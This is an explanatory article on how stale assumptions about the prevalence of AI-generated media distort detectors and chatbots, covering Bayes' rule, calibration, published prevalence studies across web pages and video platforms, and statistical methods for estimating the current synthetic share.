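# Stale Priors About How Much Media Is Synthetic

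## What it means for a prior about synthetic media to go stale

Synthetic media are images, video, audio and text that AI has generated or substantially altered. Other media are called authentic, even if their captions are false. Newsrooms, platforms and ordinary users often use software to tell the two apart. Some use a detector, which is a classifier trained for this task. Others ask a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot.

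Judging whether an item is synthetic depends partly on the item and partly on an assumption about how common synthetic items are. Statisticians call that assumption a prior: the probability that an item is synthetic before anyone has looked at it. Prevalence is the actual share of synthetic items in a given population at a given time. A prior is stale when it matched the prevalence of an earlier period but no longer matches the current one. Prevalence can change a lot in a few years. The share of public web pages with AI-generated text was low before late 2022. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that it had reached about one in four by August 2026.

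A video circulating on X by October 2026 shows a huge wave crashing over the bow of a large ship and engulfing it. The video was probably AI-generated, according to *Fact Check* (2026), an article from the fact-checking website Lead Stories. Two commercial detection tools supported that conclusion, one of them identifying ByteDance's Seedance 2 as the likely generator, and copies with an AI label had been online since at least March. Someone who has only the clip might notice that the spray moves oddly or the hull seems to bend. Those details are some evidence that it is fake, but real storms and video compression also produce strange footage. How much weight the details deserve depends on how many clips of this sort were fake to begin with.

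### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule makes that dependence exact, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1/49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed evidence is if the clip is synthetic than if it is authentic. The posterior is the probability that the clip is synthetic once prior and evidence are combined:

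posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose the ship clip has a likelihood ratio of 49/9, or about 5.4 (a figure made up to keep the arithmetic simple). At a prior of 2%, the posterior odds that the clip is fake are 49/9 × 1/49 = 1/9, which is a probability of 10%. At a prior of 30%, they are 49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3, which is a probability of 70%. Changing only the prior moves the same clip from "probably real" to "probably fake".

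Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

So replacing an old prior with a new one adds the difference between their log-odds, and that difference does not depend on the clip. Going from 2% to 30% adds ln 21, about 3.04, which multiplies the odds of every item by 21. In probabilities the effect is far from uniform:

| Likelihood ratio of the clip | Posterior at a 2% prior | Posterior at a 30% prior |
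|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 49/9 | 10% | 70% |
| 49 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 99.8% |

The prior has little effect on the conclusion about a clip with overwhelming evidence, but it can change the conclusion about an ambiguous one. Every clip with a likelihood ratio between 7/3 and 49 is less than 50% likely to be synthetic under the old prior and more than 50% likely under the new one.

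The same rule applies to a detector's flag, which is also evidence. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of verification methods, gives the example of a detector that flags 90% of synthetic items (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 1% of authentic ones (its false-positive rate). If 1% of items are synthetic, only about 48% of its flags are right. Each flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, so if 30% of items were synthetic, about 97% of its flags would be right.

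Updating the prior does not correct mistakes in the evidence term. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size when the prior changes, while the error in probability may grow or shrink. If the ship clip's true likelihood ratio were half of 49/9, the correct probability at a 2% prior would be 5% instead of 10%, a gap few users would care about. At a 30% prior, it would be 54% instead of 70%.

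### Label shift and class-conditional shift

Adding a constant is the right correction for one kind of change, called label shift, in which the prevalence changes but synthetic items and authentic items each look the same as before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, where more patients are ill but each illness looks the same as before, so the results of an already trained classifier should change with the new rate. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this "prior probability shift" and updates the posteriors by Bayes' rule. For the ship clip, label shift would mean that people post many more storm clips generated with the same tools.

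In practice, people switch the tools they use to make synthetic media. This can cause a class-conditional shift, which is a change in what synthetic or authentic items look like. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CNNSpot, a detector whose training fakes all came from the image generator ProGAN. Its scores shift towards "real" on images from generators that were not in its training data, such as Midjourney. The likelihood ratio itself is then wrong, because the detector computes it from a description of fakes that doesn't fit the new ones.

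### Calibration, discrimination and response bias

A judge is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the items it rates 70% likely to be synthetic are synthetic. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives a stricter definition, in which the stated probability of a class equals the true probability given each item's features. Label shift can destroy calibration even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose 2% of media is synthetic and a calibrated detector gives 10% to every clip with the same likelihood ratio as the ship clip. Once the prevalence reaches 30%, seven in ten of those clips are synthetic, but the detector still outputs 10%.

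Discrimination is how well a judge separates synthetic from authentic items, whichever answer it favours. Response bias is the tendency to favour one answer. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, measures both from the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR), after a function z has converted each rate into a position on a standard bell curve:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

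c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. With "AI" as the target answer, a negative c favours "AI" and a positive c favours "real".

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) describes an experiment in which two detectors had similar sensitivity (d′) but very different criteria (c). Ali ran detectors on 2,000 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 human-made ones. The Community Forensics detector caught only 7.5% of the synthetic pictures, with a single false alarm. Another detector caught 85%, with false alarms on 17% of the human-made pictures. Despite this gap, d′ was about 1.9 for Community Forensics and 2.0 for the other detector, while c was about 2.4 and roughly zero, respectively. The 1.9 is a rough figure because it relies on one false alarm. Ali's plot of the scores also shows that Community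 Forensics does separate the two groups of pictures, at a threshold far below the default.

A judge that counts both kinds of error equally should have a response bias towards "real" when fakes are rare. Suppose its scores for authentic and fake items follow bell curves of equal width, with a d′ of 2. At a prevalence of 2%, the best c is about 1.9, and the judge catches 17% of fakes while wrongly flagging 0.2% of authentic items. At 30%, the best c is about 0.4, and it catches 72% of fakes while wrongly flagging 8% of authentic items. If prevalence rises from 2% to 30% and the judge keeps its old c, it still catches only 17% of fakes and misses most of those it could have caught by updating.

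### Where the prior sits

A detector's raw output, called a logit, estimates the log posterior odds. Yang and colleagues write it as the log-likelihood ratio plus the log prior odds, both taken from the training data. The mix of real and fake images in that data therefore sets the detector's prior. A detector trained on equal numbers of each has prior odds of 1 and would give the ship clip 84%. Engineers chose this prior for convenience, and it probably never matched any period, so it is not strictly stale.

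A stale prior can also be corrected by changing the threshold. Operators commonly flag whatever scores above 50%, and moving that threshold has the same effect on decisions as adding a constant to every logit. If a detector has a built-in prior of 2% but 30% of media is now synthetic, the equivalent threshold is about 4.5%. All this assumes that the detector has learned its training data well enough for its scores to behave like probabilities, which is only approximately true of real detectors.

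A general-purpose model has no such term to inspect, so experimenters have to infer its prior from its answers. Its developers train it on text and images gathered up to a knowledge cutoff, then shape its answers in post-training with further examples and feedback. Both stages can affect the prior, which presumably depends on how often people before the cutoff wrote that a striking picture had turned out to be fake, and on whatever caution post-training rewarded.

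An old model can lean towards "fake", even though fakes were rarer when its developers collected the data. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3, whose pre-training data ended in 2024, that the year was 2025. Karpathy supplied news articles, images and search results, and the model dismissed them as AI-generated fakes, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

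Zhang and Stadie (*One Fabrication Is Enough*, 2026) measured something similar for text, but the matching experiment on images or video is missing. They showed four models news passages dated after the models' knowledge cutoffs, one at a time, and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones (20% to 68%, depending on the model).

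This pattern could come from a prior that is too high or from a misreading of the evidence. If a model doesn't recognise a major story from before its training cutoff, that is decent evidence that someone invented the story. After the cutoff, every story is unfamiliar, true or false, so the likelihood ratio of unfamiliarity drops to about 1. A model that still treats unfamiliarity as suspicious will call real news fake even if its prior is accurate.

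Knowledge of events does help a model judge whether an image is real. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors and general-purpose models on images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for news stories. One showed the Hollywood sign in a wildfire. Kimi K3 judged it fake, partly because the sign had survived the fire, while GPT-5.6 Sol judged it real because of its lighting and terrain. Without a search tool, a model can make that sort of check only for events its training data covers.

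### Why dramatic footage needs its own prior

A prevalence always belongs to a population, and "all video" is the wrong population for the ship clip. Cameras rarely catch a wave swallowing a ship. A generator produces one on request, and people who want attention have good reason to request it. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

prior odds for dramatic clips = (share of synthetic clips that are dramatic ÷ share of authentic clips that are dramatic) × prior odds for all clips

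Say 2% of all clips are synthetic, and dramatic scenes like this make up 21% of synthetic clips but only 1% of authentic ones. The prior for a dramatic clip is then 30%. The odds have risen by the same factor of 21 as before, but here no time has passed. A judge can therefore hold an up-to-date prior for video in general and still be badly wrong about the videos people ask about.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides some evidence for the direction of this effect. It analyzes more than 150,000 pairs of X posts and Community Notes, which are user-written corrections. Among the most engaging 1% of posts each month, AI-generated images were on average 1.56 times as common as in the whole collection, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. The ratio for dramatic footage in general is still a guess, because viral posts aren't necessarily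 dramatic and the collection includes only posts that a note had called misleading or potentially misleading.

The ratio can also change quickly. The number of notes on AI-generated videos jumped after the public releases of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, so a prior for dramatic clips may go stale within months.

The judge can count the rarity of real footage of such waves either in the prior or as evidence from the clip, but not both. If the prior already reflects that rarity, treating "this looks too spectacular to be real" as further evidence counts it twice.

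### Authentic footage with a false caption

After a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, someone posted authentic footage of it on X with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) documents that the chatbot Grok repeated the false location and also misidentified a real photograph of the fire as AI-generated. A better prior about synthetic media might have prevented the error about the photograph, but it could not have prevented the one about the location, because the footage was authentic. Publishing a correction does not reliably prevent such errors either. In a wider analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from multiple chatbots about fake content and false claims, both before and after it had written about them.

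False captions are also the more common problem, at least among posts that users have challenged. Chrysidis and colleagues classified 60% of the misleading images in their collection and 76% of the videos as authentic media in a misleading context. A perfect detector of synthetic media would flag none of them. Yu and colleagues also include openly disclosed AI images from advertising campaigns, which deceive nobody about their origin.

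Jia and colleagues treat synthetic origin and factual truth as separate claims, each with its own evidence. They note that even a valid cryptographic signature on a file cannot establish that the scene is true. The prior discussed here is about origin, so anyone who estimates it from the share of *misleading* posts will get the wrong number.

### How common fakes are, and what they look like

A judge can be out of date about how common fakes are or about what they look like, and only the first is a stale prior. Chrysidis and colleagues isolated the second fairly well by testing six systems on images from 2023 to 2025, half of them AI-generated in each year. Because that share was fixed, a change in prevalence cannot explain why the systems got worse at detecting fakes. The detector RINE caught 75% of AI-generated images from early 2023 but 39% of those from late 2025, and Gemma 3, a general-purpose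 model, fell from 82% to 62%. False-positive rates stayed roughly level. If RINE's overall false-positive rate of 31% is applied to both periods, its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes fakes from authentic images, falls from about 1.2 to 0.2, which is close to guessing.

Adjusting the prior can't recover that kind of loss. Yu and colleagues measured it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic image scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or the prevalence, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. All ten purely visual detectors they tested scored 7 to 45 points lower on the study's circulating images than on average across older benchmarks.

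The milder cases are harder to diagnose. Yang and colleagues assume that a detector understates the log-likelihood ratio by roughly the same amount for every fake from a new generator. On that assumption, an outdated model of what fakes look like adds one constant to the error, an outdated estimate of their share adds another, and the detector's output shows only the sum. A detector that passes too many fakes as real may have too low a prior, or it may rely on artifacts that newer generators no longer leave. Testing it on fakes from generators it already recognizes, mixed with authentic items at today's prevalence, can help separate the two explanations. In this test, a stale prior will still distort the detector's stated probabilities, but an outdated model of newer fakes will not.

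## How much media is synthetic, and what each figure counts

Testing a judge at today's prevalence of synthetic media requires a figure for that prevalence. Published figures range from under 1%, for text on US government web pages in the first half of 2026, to 97%, for videos under a TikTok hashtag for children's cartoons. The figures are compatible because researchers have counted different populations: web pages, new articles, videos that an app recommends, posts weighted by their views, and posts that somebody has already disputed.

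Counting views instead of uploads can change a figure several-fold. Suppose 40% of a platform's new videos are synthetic, and each gets on average a quarter as many views as an authentic one. Synthetic videos would then account for only 14% of views. The synthetic share may be different again among the videos a platform recommends to new users, and among disputed items, since people are more likely to challenge a video of a missile strike than one of a dancing cat.

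### Web pages and new articles

The synthetic share of media is best measured for web text, though that share is a poor guide to images or video. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through an AI-text detector called Open Pangram. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, the detector flagged 10% as written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it flagged more than a third. The two results are consistent if roughly 70% of the pages in the archive are older than ChatGPT.

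The share also depends on who runs the site. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages, and 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure is based on only about five flagged pages out of 669. In 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages, so around one percentage point of the current .com figure is probably false alarms.

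Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers a narrower population, English-language articles and listicles, and groups them by quarter of publication. Graphite, a marketing firm, sampled 55,400 of them from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. The share of articles that were mostly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two. It has been level since, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

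Pew's share is still rising while Graphite's is flat. Both can be right because Pew measures everything on the web and Graphite measures only what is new. If half of all new pages are AI-written, the AI-written share of the whole web keeps rising towards half for years while the share of new pages stays the same. A judge therefore needs a much higher prior that a text is AI-written for an article from last week than for a random page. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates one page in four, which falls between the Pew and Graphite figures.

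Graphite tested its detectors, and each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and on average missed fewer than 2% of articles that Graphite had generated with three recent models. Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had rewritten, so if more writers now edit their AI drafts, the detectors could show a plateau when the real trend is still upward. The sample also includes only pages with a machine-readable "article" tag, which sites competing for search traffic are probably more likely to use.

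The estimate that half of new articles are AI-generated counts what is published, not what people read. Graphite reports that in a separate study, AI-generated articles mostly did not appear in Google and ChatGPT. It suspects they also get less traffic, but it did not measure that.

### Recommended videos and search results

The most widely quoted figures for video come from counting AI-generated videos in the feeds of new accounts. For the *AI Slop Report*, staff at the video-editing company Kapwing scrolled through the first 500 YouTube Shorts on a new account in October 2025 and judged 104 (21%) to be AI-generated. They repeated the exercise on TikTok in May 2026 for *The TikTok AI Slop Report* and judged 294 of 500 videos (59%) to be AI-generated.

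Kapwing's figures for TikTok and YouTube come from tests seven months apart, and the number of AI-generated videos was growing quickly in that period. Kapwing concludes that TikTok serves new users nearly three times as much AI slop as YouTube, and *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two figures as results of the same study. But the gap could come from the platforms, the passage of time or both.

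One algorithm selected all 500 TikTok videos for one account, adjusting its selections to what the user had just watched. The videos were therefore not independent draws, which would have given a margin of error of about four percentage points. An account in another country might have received quite a different mix. The reviewers also counted only videos whose AI origin was obvious, along with low-quality compilations that had clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers, so they would have classed a convincing fake as authentic.

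Kapwing's larger sample, 10,742 TikTok videos featured on popular hashtag pages, shows how much the share varies within one platform:

| TikTok category | Share judged to be AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

Under #cartoonkids, 97 of the 100 videos were slop. A judge that used one prior for all of TikTok would far overestimate the chance that a fashion video is slop and far underestimate it for a cartoon.

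*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by the group AI Forensics, examines AI-generated content in TikTok and Instagram search results. The researchers chose search results over feeds because they depend less on the account's history. In June 2025 they searched for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland, and examined the top 30 results by hand. About 25% of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, while on Instagram they found only 13 such posts in total. More than 80% of the AI content they found was photorealistic. The data cover a few days and a few hashtags, and they are now about 18 months old.

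### Uploads and views

Only the platforms can count uploads directly, and they publish little data. According to Kapwing, TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but we would need the total number of videos to calculate what share that is.

Accounts that upload many synthetic videos can reach large audiences. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content. In a month it recorded more than 43,000 posts, most of them AI-made, with 4.5 billion views, or about 100,000 views per post. The accounts were chosen because they mass-produce AI content, so the average doesn't measure how an ordinary synthetic video performs.

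Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) comes closest to measuring what people see. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, and its partners collected 3.3 million posts from October 2025 by searching six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for keywords about the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics. They then drew 500 posts per platform and country at random, weighted by views, so that a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged which posts were misleading and which of those contained AI-generated images or video.

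AI-generated posts made up 24% of the misinformation on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram. These are percentages of misleading posts, not of all posts. The fact-checkers judged about 25% of the TikTok sample and 12% of the YouTube sample to be misleading. Multiplying the two shares for each platform shows that misleading AI posts made up about 6% of what people saw on these subjects on TikTok and 2% on YouTube. The full synthetic share must be higher, because the fact-checkers did not look for AI in accurate posts.

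### Disputed images and videos

Fact-checkers have the longest records, and for most of the time those records cover, false visual claims usually paired an authentic picture with a false story. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) is a large survey of misleading media based on fact-checkers' work. Chrysidis and colleagues cite it among the evidence that false context remained the most common form of visual misinformation even as AI-generated content rose rapidly.

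In Chrysidis and colleagues' collection of X posts with Community Notes, 16.3% of the misleading images and 12.8% of the misleading videos from 2021 to January 2026 were AI-generated. Because these figures pool five years, they probably understate the current share. The number of AI-generated images in the collection rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025, although part of the growth may reflect an increase in the number of notes.

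The labels in that collection are based on keywords in the notes and classifications by Gemma 3. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels for images and 87% for videos. The model's input included the text of the note as well as the post, so a note that wrongly called a picture AI-generated could have caused the model to mislabel it.

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the UK charity fact-checks. That total presumably includes spoken and written claims with no picture, in which case the share among images and videos would be higher. But Full Fact chooses which cases to check, so covering more AI fakes would raise the figure even if the number in circulation stayed the same.

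### Wars, disasters and attacks

Few counts cover dramatic footage. The most specific one concerns the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Israeli Internet Association analysed 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations in 23 countries. About a fifth of the false content was AI-generated, while more than 70% was real material taken out of context. Of the items, 84% were videos, 44% showed damage to buildings or infrastructure, and 39% showed explosions, fire or smoke.

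The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) called the same conflict "the first AI war". In one of its examples, the Tehran Times posted a video on X of a ruined Tel Aviv that came from a TikTok account devoted to AI-generated scenes of destruction. Such examples show that AI fakes reached large audiences, but anyone who based a prior on them alone would probably overestimate how much of the false footage was synthetic.

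After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the think tank Brookings counted Community Notes that mention AI. These made up 1.5% of all notes around the 2024 US election and 7% to 8% in the two months before the analysis. More than 5,000 had appeared since the war began. The percentages cover notes on every subject, so they do not measure how much war footage is synthetic.

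Counting notes that mention AI is also a poor way to measure AI-generated media. The search terms included "bot" and "ChatGPT", so the count would include complaints about automated accounts and notes that cited a chatbot as evidence. The search may miss more relevant notes than it wrongly includes. In Chrysidis and colleagues' collection, only 61% of notes on AI-generated images and 53% of notes on AI-generated videos mentioned AI or an AI model. The Brookings analysis also includes notes on posts without images or video. The synthetic share of disputed war footage could therefore be well above 8%.

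All these counts leave out authentic footage that nobody challenged. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) included it in *Drowning in AI Slop*. In late August 2026, they collected posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube using 15 keywords related to public risks, including "war", "disaster", "explosion" and "storm". They annotated a random sample of 400 by hand and found 43 deepfakes (11%). Following EU guidelines, they defined a deepfake as generated or manipulated media that looks realistic and could pass as authentic.

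That 11% is the closest thing to a prior for dramatic posts, but it is rough. With 43 cases, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 8% to 14%. The keywords also included "kids", "celebrity" and "politician", and the study gives no separate figure for wars and disasters. The annotators required clear visual signs to call a post synthetic, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

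To measure this directly, researchers would have to take a random sample of the clips that circulate after an attack or a storm, including real ones, and establish the origin of each. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement, so a prior of 30% for a clip like the wave crashing over the ship is still a guess.

### Counting AI labels

Platforms now label much AI-generated content, but counting those labels gives too low a figure for prevalence. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 43 deepfakes in 400 posts, and only 14 of them (33%) carried an AI label. Counting only labelled deepfakes would have given a prevalence of 3.5% instead of 11%. The study's summary describes these labels as platform-applied, but the count seems to include some that users added with the platform's tool. If so, the platforms labelled fewer than 14 themselves.

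The researchers also ran a controlled test. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, uploaded them from empty accounts and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%):

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
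| X | 7 of 17 |

These were easy cases because 15 of the 17 files still carried a machine-readable signal of their AI origin, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. Someone who wants to deceive can often remove such a signal, and the platforms also strip many of them. When the researchers downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools can read. This makes a saved and reposted copy harder to label than the original.

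Multiplying the number of labeled posts by a fixed factor would not reliably estimate the number of synthetic posts, because the share of synthetic posts with a label varies too much. Science Feedback found labels on 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation. An earlier upload test by the publication Indicator found them on about a third of AI posts (169 of 516) across five platforms.

Differences in labelling also make it hard to compare platforms or interpret trends. Among the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with risk keywords, 19% on Instagram and 1% on X had an AI label. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how much is synthetic, but Instagram also labelled twice as many of the test uploads as X did. On YouTube, the labelled share rose sharply for videos uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, shortly after the company introduced a new detection system. The rise could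 reflect more synthetic videos, better detection or both.

Human annotation has gaps as well. Five posts that the experts had judged authentic or unclear carried a platform's AI label.

### The forecast of 90% by 2026

*Facing Reality*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by the EU police agency Europol, cites an expert estimate that "as much as 90%" of online content may be synthetic by 2026. People tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat the estimate. For example, Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) describes it as an estimate that 90% of online content would be AI-generated.

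Among the populations measured, only narrow ones such as #cartoonkids are more than 90% synthetic. The figures for broad populations are much lower. The July 2026 figure for English-language web pages is 10%. The synthetic share of new articles has levelled off near 50%, and the highest figure for a general video feed is 59%, from one new TikTok account.

The forecast was far too high for the content these studies count, but it is hard to score precisely because "online content" could mean files, pages, posts or views. Europol also defines synthetic media as anything that AI has generated or manipulated. The broadest reading of that definition could include every phone photo that software has automatically sharpened, and none of these studies counts those.

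If 10% of web pages are AI-written, a judge that took the 90% forecast as its prior would overstate the odds that a page is AI-written by a factor of 81, because it would start from odds of 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 9.

### Which share a newsroom, a platform and a chatbot need

The right prior is the synthetic share of the items that a judge will actually receive. For most judges, the published figures are only rough substitutes:

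| Task | Share it needs | Nearest published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newsroom verifies a war clip | Clips that reach its verification desk | The Jerusalem Post: about 20% of false content, June 2025 | Authentic clips with accurate captions |
| A platform labels new posts | Uploads | None for a whole platform | |
| A platform assesses what its users see | Views | Science Feedback: implies at least 6% on TikTok and 2% on YouTube, October 2025 | AI posts that do not mislead, and most subjects |
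| A platform checks its feed for new users | Recommendations | Kapwing: 59% on TikTok, May 2026 | Every account but one |
| A chatbot answers "is this real?" | Items that users ask about | Chrysidis and colleagues: 16% of images and 13% of videos, 2021 to January 2026 | Authentic items that users doubt but that are not misleading |

A newsroom that used the 20% figure as its prior would probably set it too high. If, for example, half of the war clips it receives are authentic and accurately described, and a fifth of the other half are AI-generated, its prior should be 10%. The newsroom could replace these assumptions with its own data by recording the origin of every clip it checks, including those that turn out to be real.

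Platforms could measure uploads, views and recommendations from their own data, but this is harder for outsiders. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of posts under the EU's data-access rules, and only LinkedIn supplied one.

The most relevant figure for a chatbot is the synthetic share of the items people ask it about, which is also the least known. Demand is large. Michigan Public (2025) describes an analysis by the research group DFRLab of more than 100,000 posts in which X users asked Grok questions during the first three days of the June 2025 war. People mostly ask about footage they already doubt, so the synthetic share is probably higher than in an ordinary feed. But they also ask about authentic footage, which a chatbot can wrongly call fake if its prior is too high. During the 2026 war, according to Brookings, Grok flagged videos of the Israeli prime minister,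 Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes, which fuelled rumours about his whereabouts.

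## Estimating the current share with an imperfect detector

No published figure describes the clips that one particular newsroom or platform receives, but an operator that runs a detector on all of them can use the share it flags as a rough measure of how many are synthetic. That share includes authentic clips flagged by mistake and leaves out fakes the detector missed. If the operator knows how often each error happens, it can correct for both.

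### Correcting the flagged share

Suppose a share π of the clips is synthetic. The detector flags those at its true-positive rate (TPR) and the authentic ones at its false-positive rate (FPR), so

flagged share = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

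If a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 30.5% of a platform's new clips, the estimated synthetic share is (30.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 30%. The raw figure is nearly right here only because the errors almost cancel. Out of every 1,000 clips, the detector wrongly flags 35 authentic ones and misses 30 synthetic ones. At a prevalence of 2%, the errors don't cancel, and the detector flags 6.7% of clips, more than three times the true share. The same correction brings the estimate back to 2%.

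The accuracy of the formula's estimate depends on the accuracy of the error rates used in it. A mistake in the false-positive rate matters most when fakes are rare. If 2% of clips are synthetic and the formula uses a false-positive rate of 5% when the real rate is 7%, it returns 4.3%, more than double the true share.

A mistake in the true-positive rate multiplies the estimate by a constant factor. Suppose people switch to new generators and the detector now catches only 60% of fakes. If 30% of clips are still synthetic, the detector flags 21.5%. An operator who still assumes a true-positive rate of 90% calculates (21.5 − 5) ÷ 85, or 19%. Fakes would seem to have become about a third less common, even though their share hadn't changed.

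Leaving out the division gives a more cautious figure. The flagged share minus the false-positive rate cannot exceed the prevalence, whatever the true-positive rate is. In the example, this lower bound is 25.5% before the new generators and 16.5% after, and it holds both times. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites earlier research that used such a lower bound for AI-written peer reviews and another study that applied the full correction to scientific preprints.

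### More than two classes

Some detectors give more than two answers; one might sort images into authentic, AI-edited and fully generated. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a version of the correction for any number of classes. It is called black-box shift estimation because it needs only the classifier's answers.

The operator first runs the detector on labelled items and records how often items of each true class get each answer. This table is the confusion matrix. Each possible answer then gives one equation for the new, unlabelled items:

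share of items with answer i = sum over classes j of (rate at which class j gets answer i) × (prevalence of class j)

With three classes there are three equations and three unknown prevalences, and inverting the matrix solves them. With two classes the equations are

flagged share = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

passed share = (1 − TPR) × π + (1 − FPR) × (1 − π)

and the solution is the Rogan–Gladen formula. Lipton and colleagues learned only after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of their estimator in 1966.

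The method works even if the detector is biased or badly calibrated, because the confusion matrix records its mistakes. It assumes that each class looks as it did in the labelled data, which is called the label-shift assumption. The labelled data must also include every class that now occurs, and the matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means that the true-positive and false-positive rates differ.

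Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, and increases when the detector separates the classes poorly. In the two-class formula, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of 1.2 points in the prevalence if the true-positive and false-positive rates are 90% and 5%, and ten points if they are 30% and 20%. A small sample can produce a negative estimate if the flagged share falls below the false-positive rate.

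An operator can also use the same equations to test whether the prevalence has changed. If the assumptions hold, the mix of answers changes exactly when the prevalence does, so the operator can compare this month's answers with last month's without labelling anything. But a new generator breaks the assumptions. In the example above, the flagged share fell from 30.5% to 21.5% while the prevalence stayed at 30%, so the test would have given a false positive.

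### Using scores instead of flags

Counting flags discards information, because a clip that scores 51% counts the same as one that scores 99.9%. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses the scores themselves. Saerens and Decaestecker recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* (2022) that the work began with a remote sensing problem, classifying the pixels of images by land cover.

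Their method is a form of expectation-maximisation, a general technique that alternates between estimating hidden labels and estimating the quantities that depend on them. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, set out the steps:

1. Take the prior from the training data as the first guess at the current prevalence.
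2. Recalculate every clip's posterior under the current guess. This multiplies the odds from the detector's original score by the ratio of the guessed prior odds to the training prior odds.
3. Average the new posteriors over all clips. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the detector from the first example learned from equal numbers of real and fake clips and gives a score of 94.7% to clips it flags and 9.5% to the rest. These are the correct probabilities that a clip is fake at a prior of 50%. In the new traffic, 30.5% of clips get the high score, so the average score is 35.5%, which becomes the next guess for the share of fakes. At a prior of 35.5%, the two scores become 90.8% and 5.5%, and their average is 31.5%. The next two rounds give 30.4% and 30.1%, and the guess settles at 30%.

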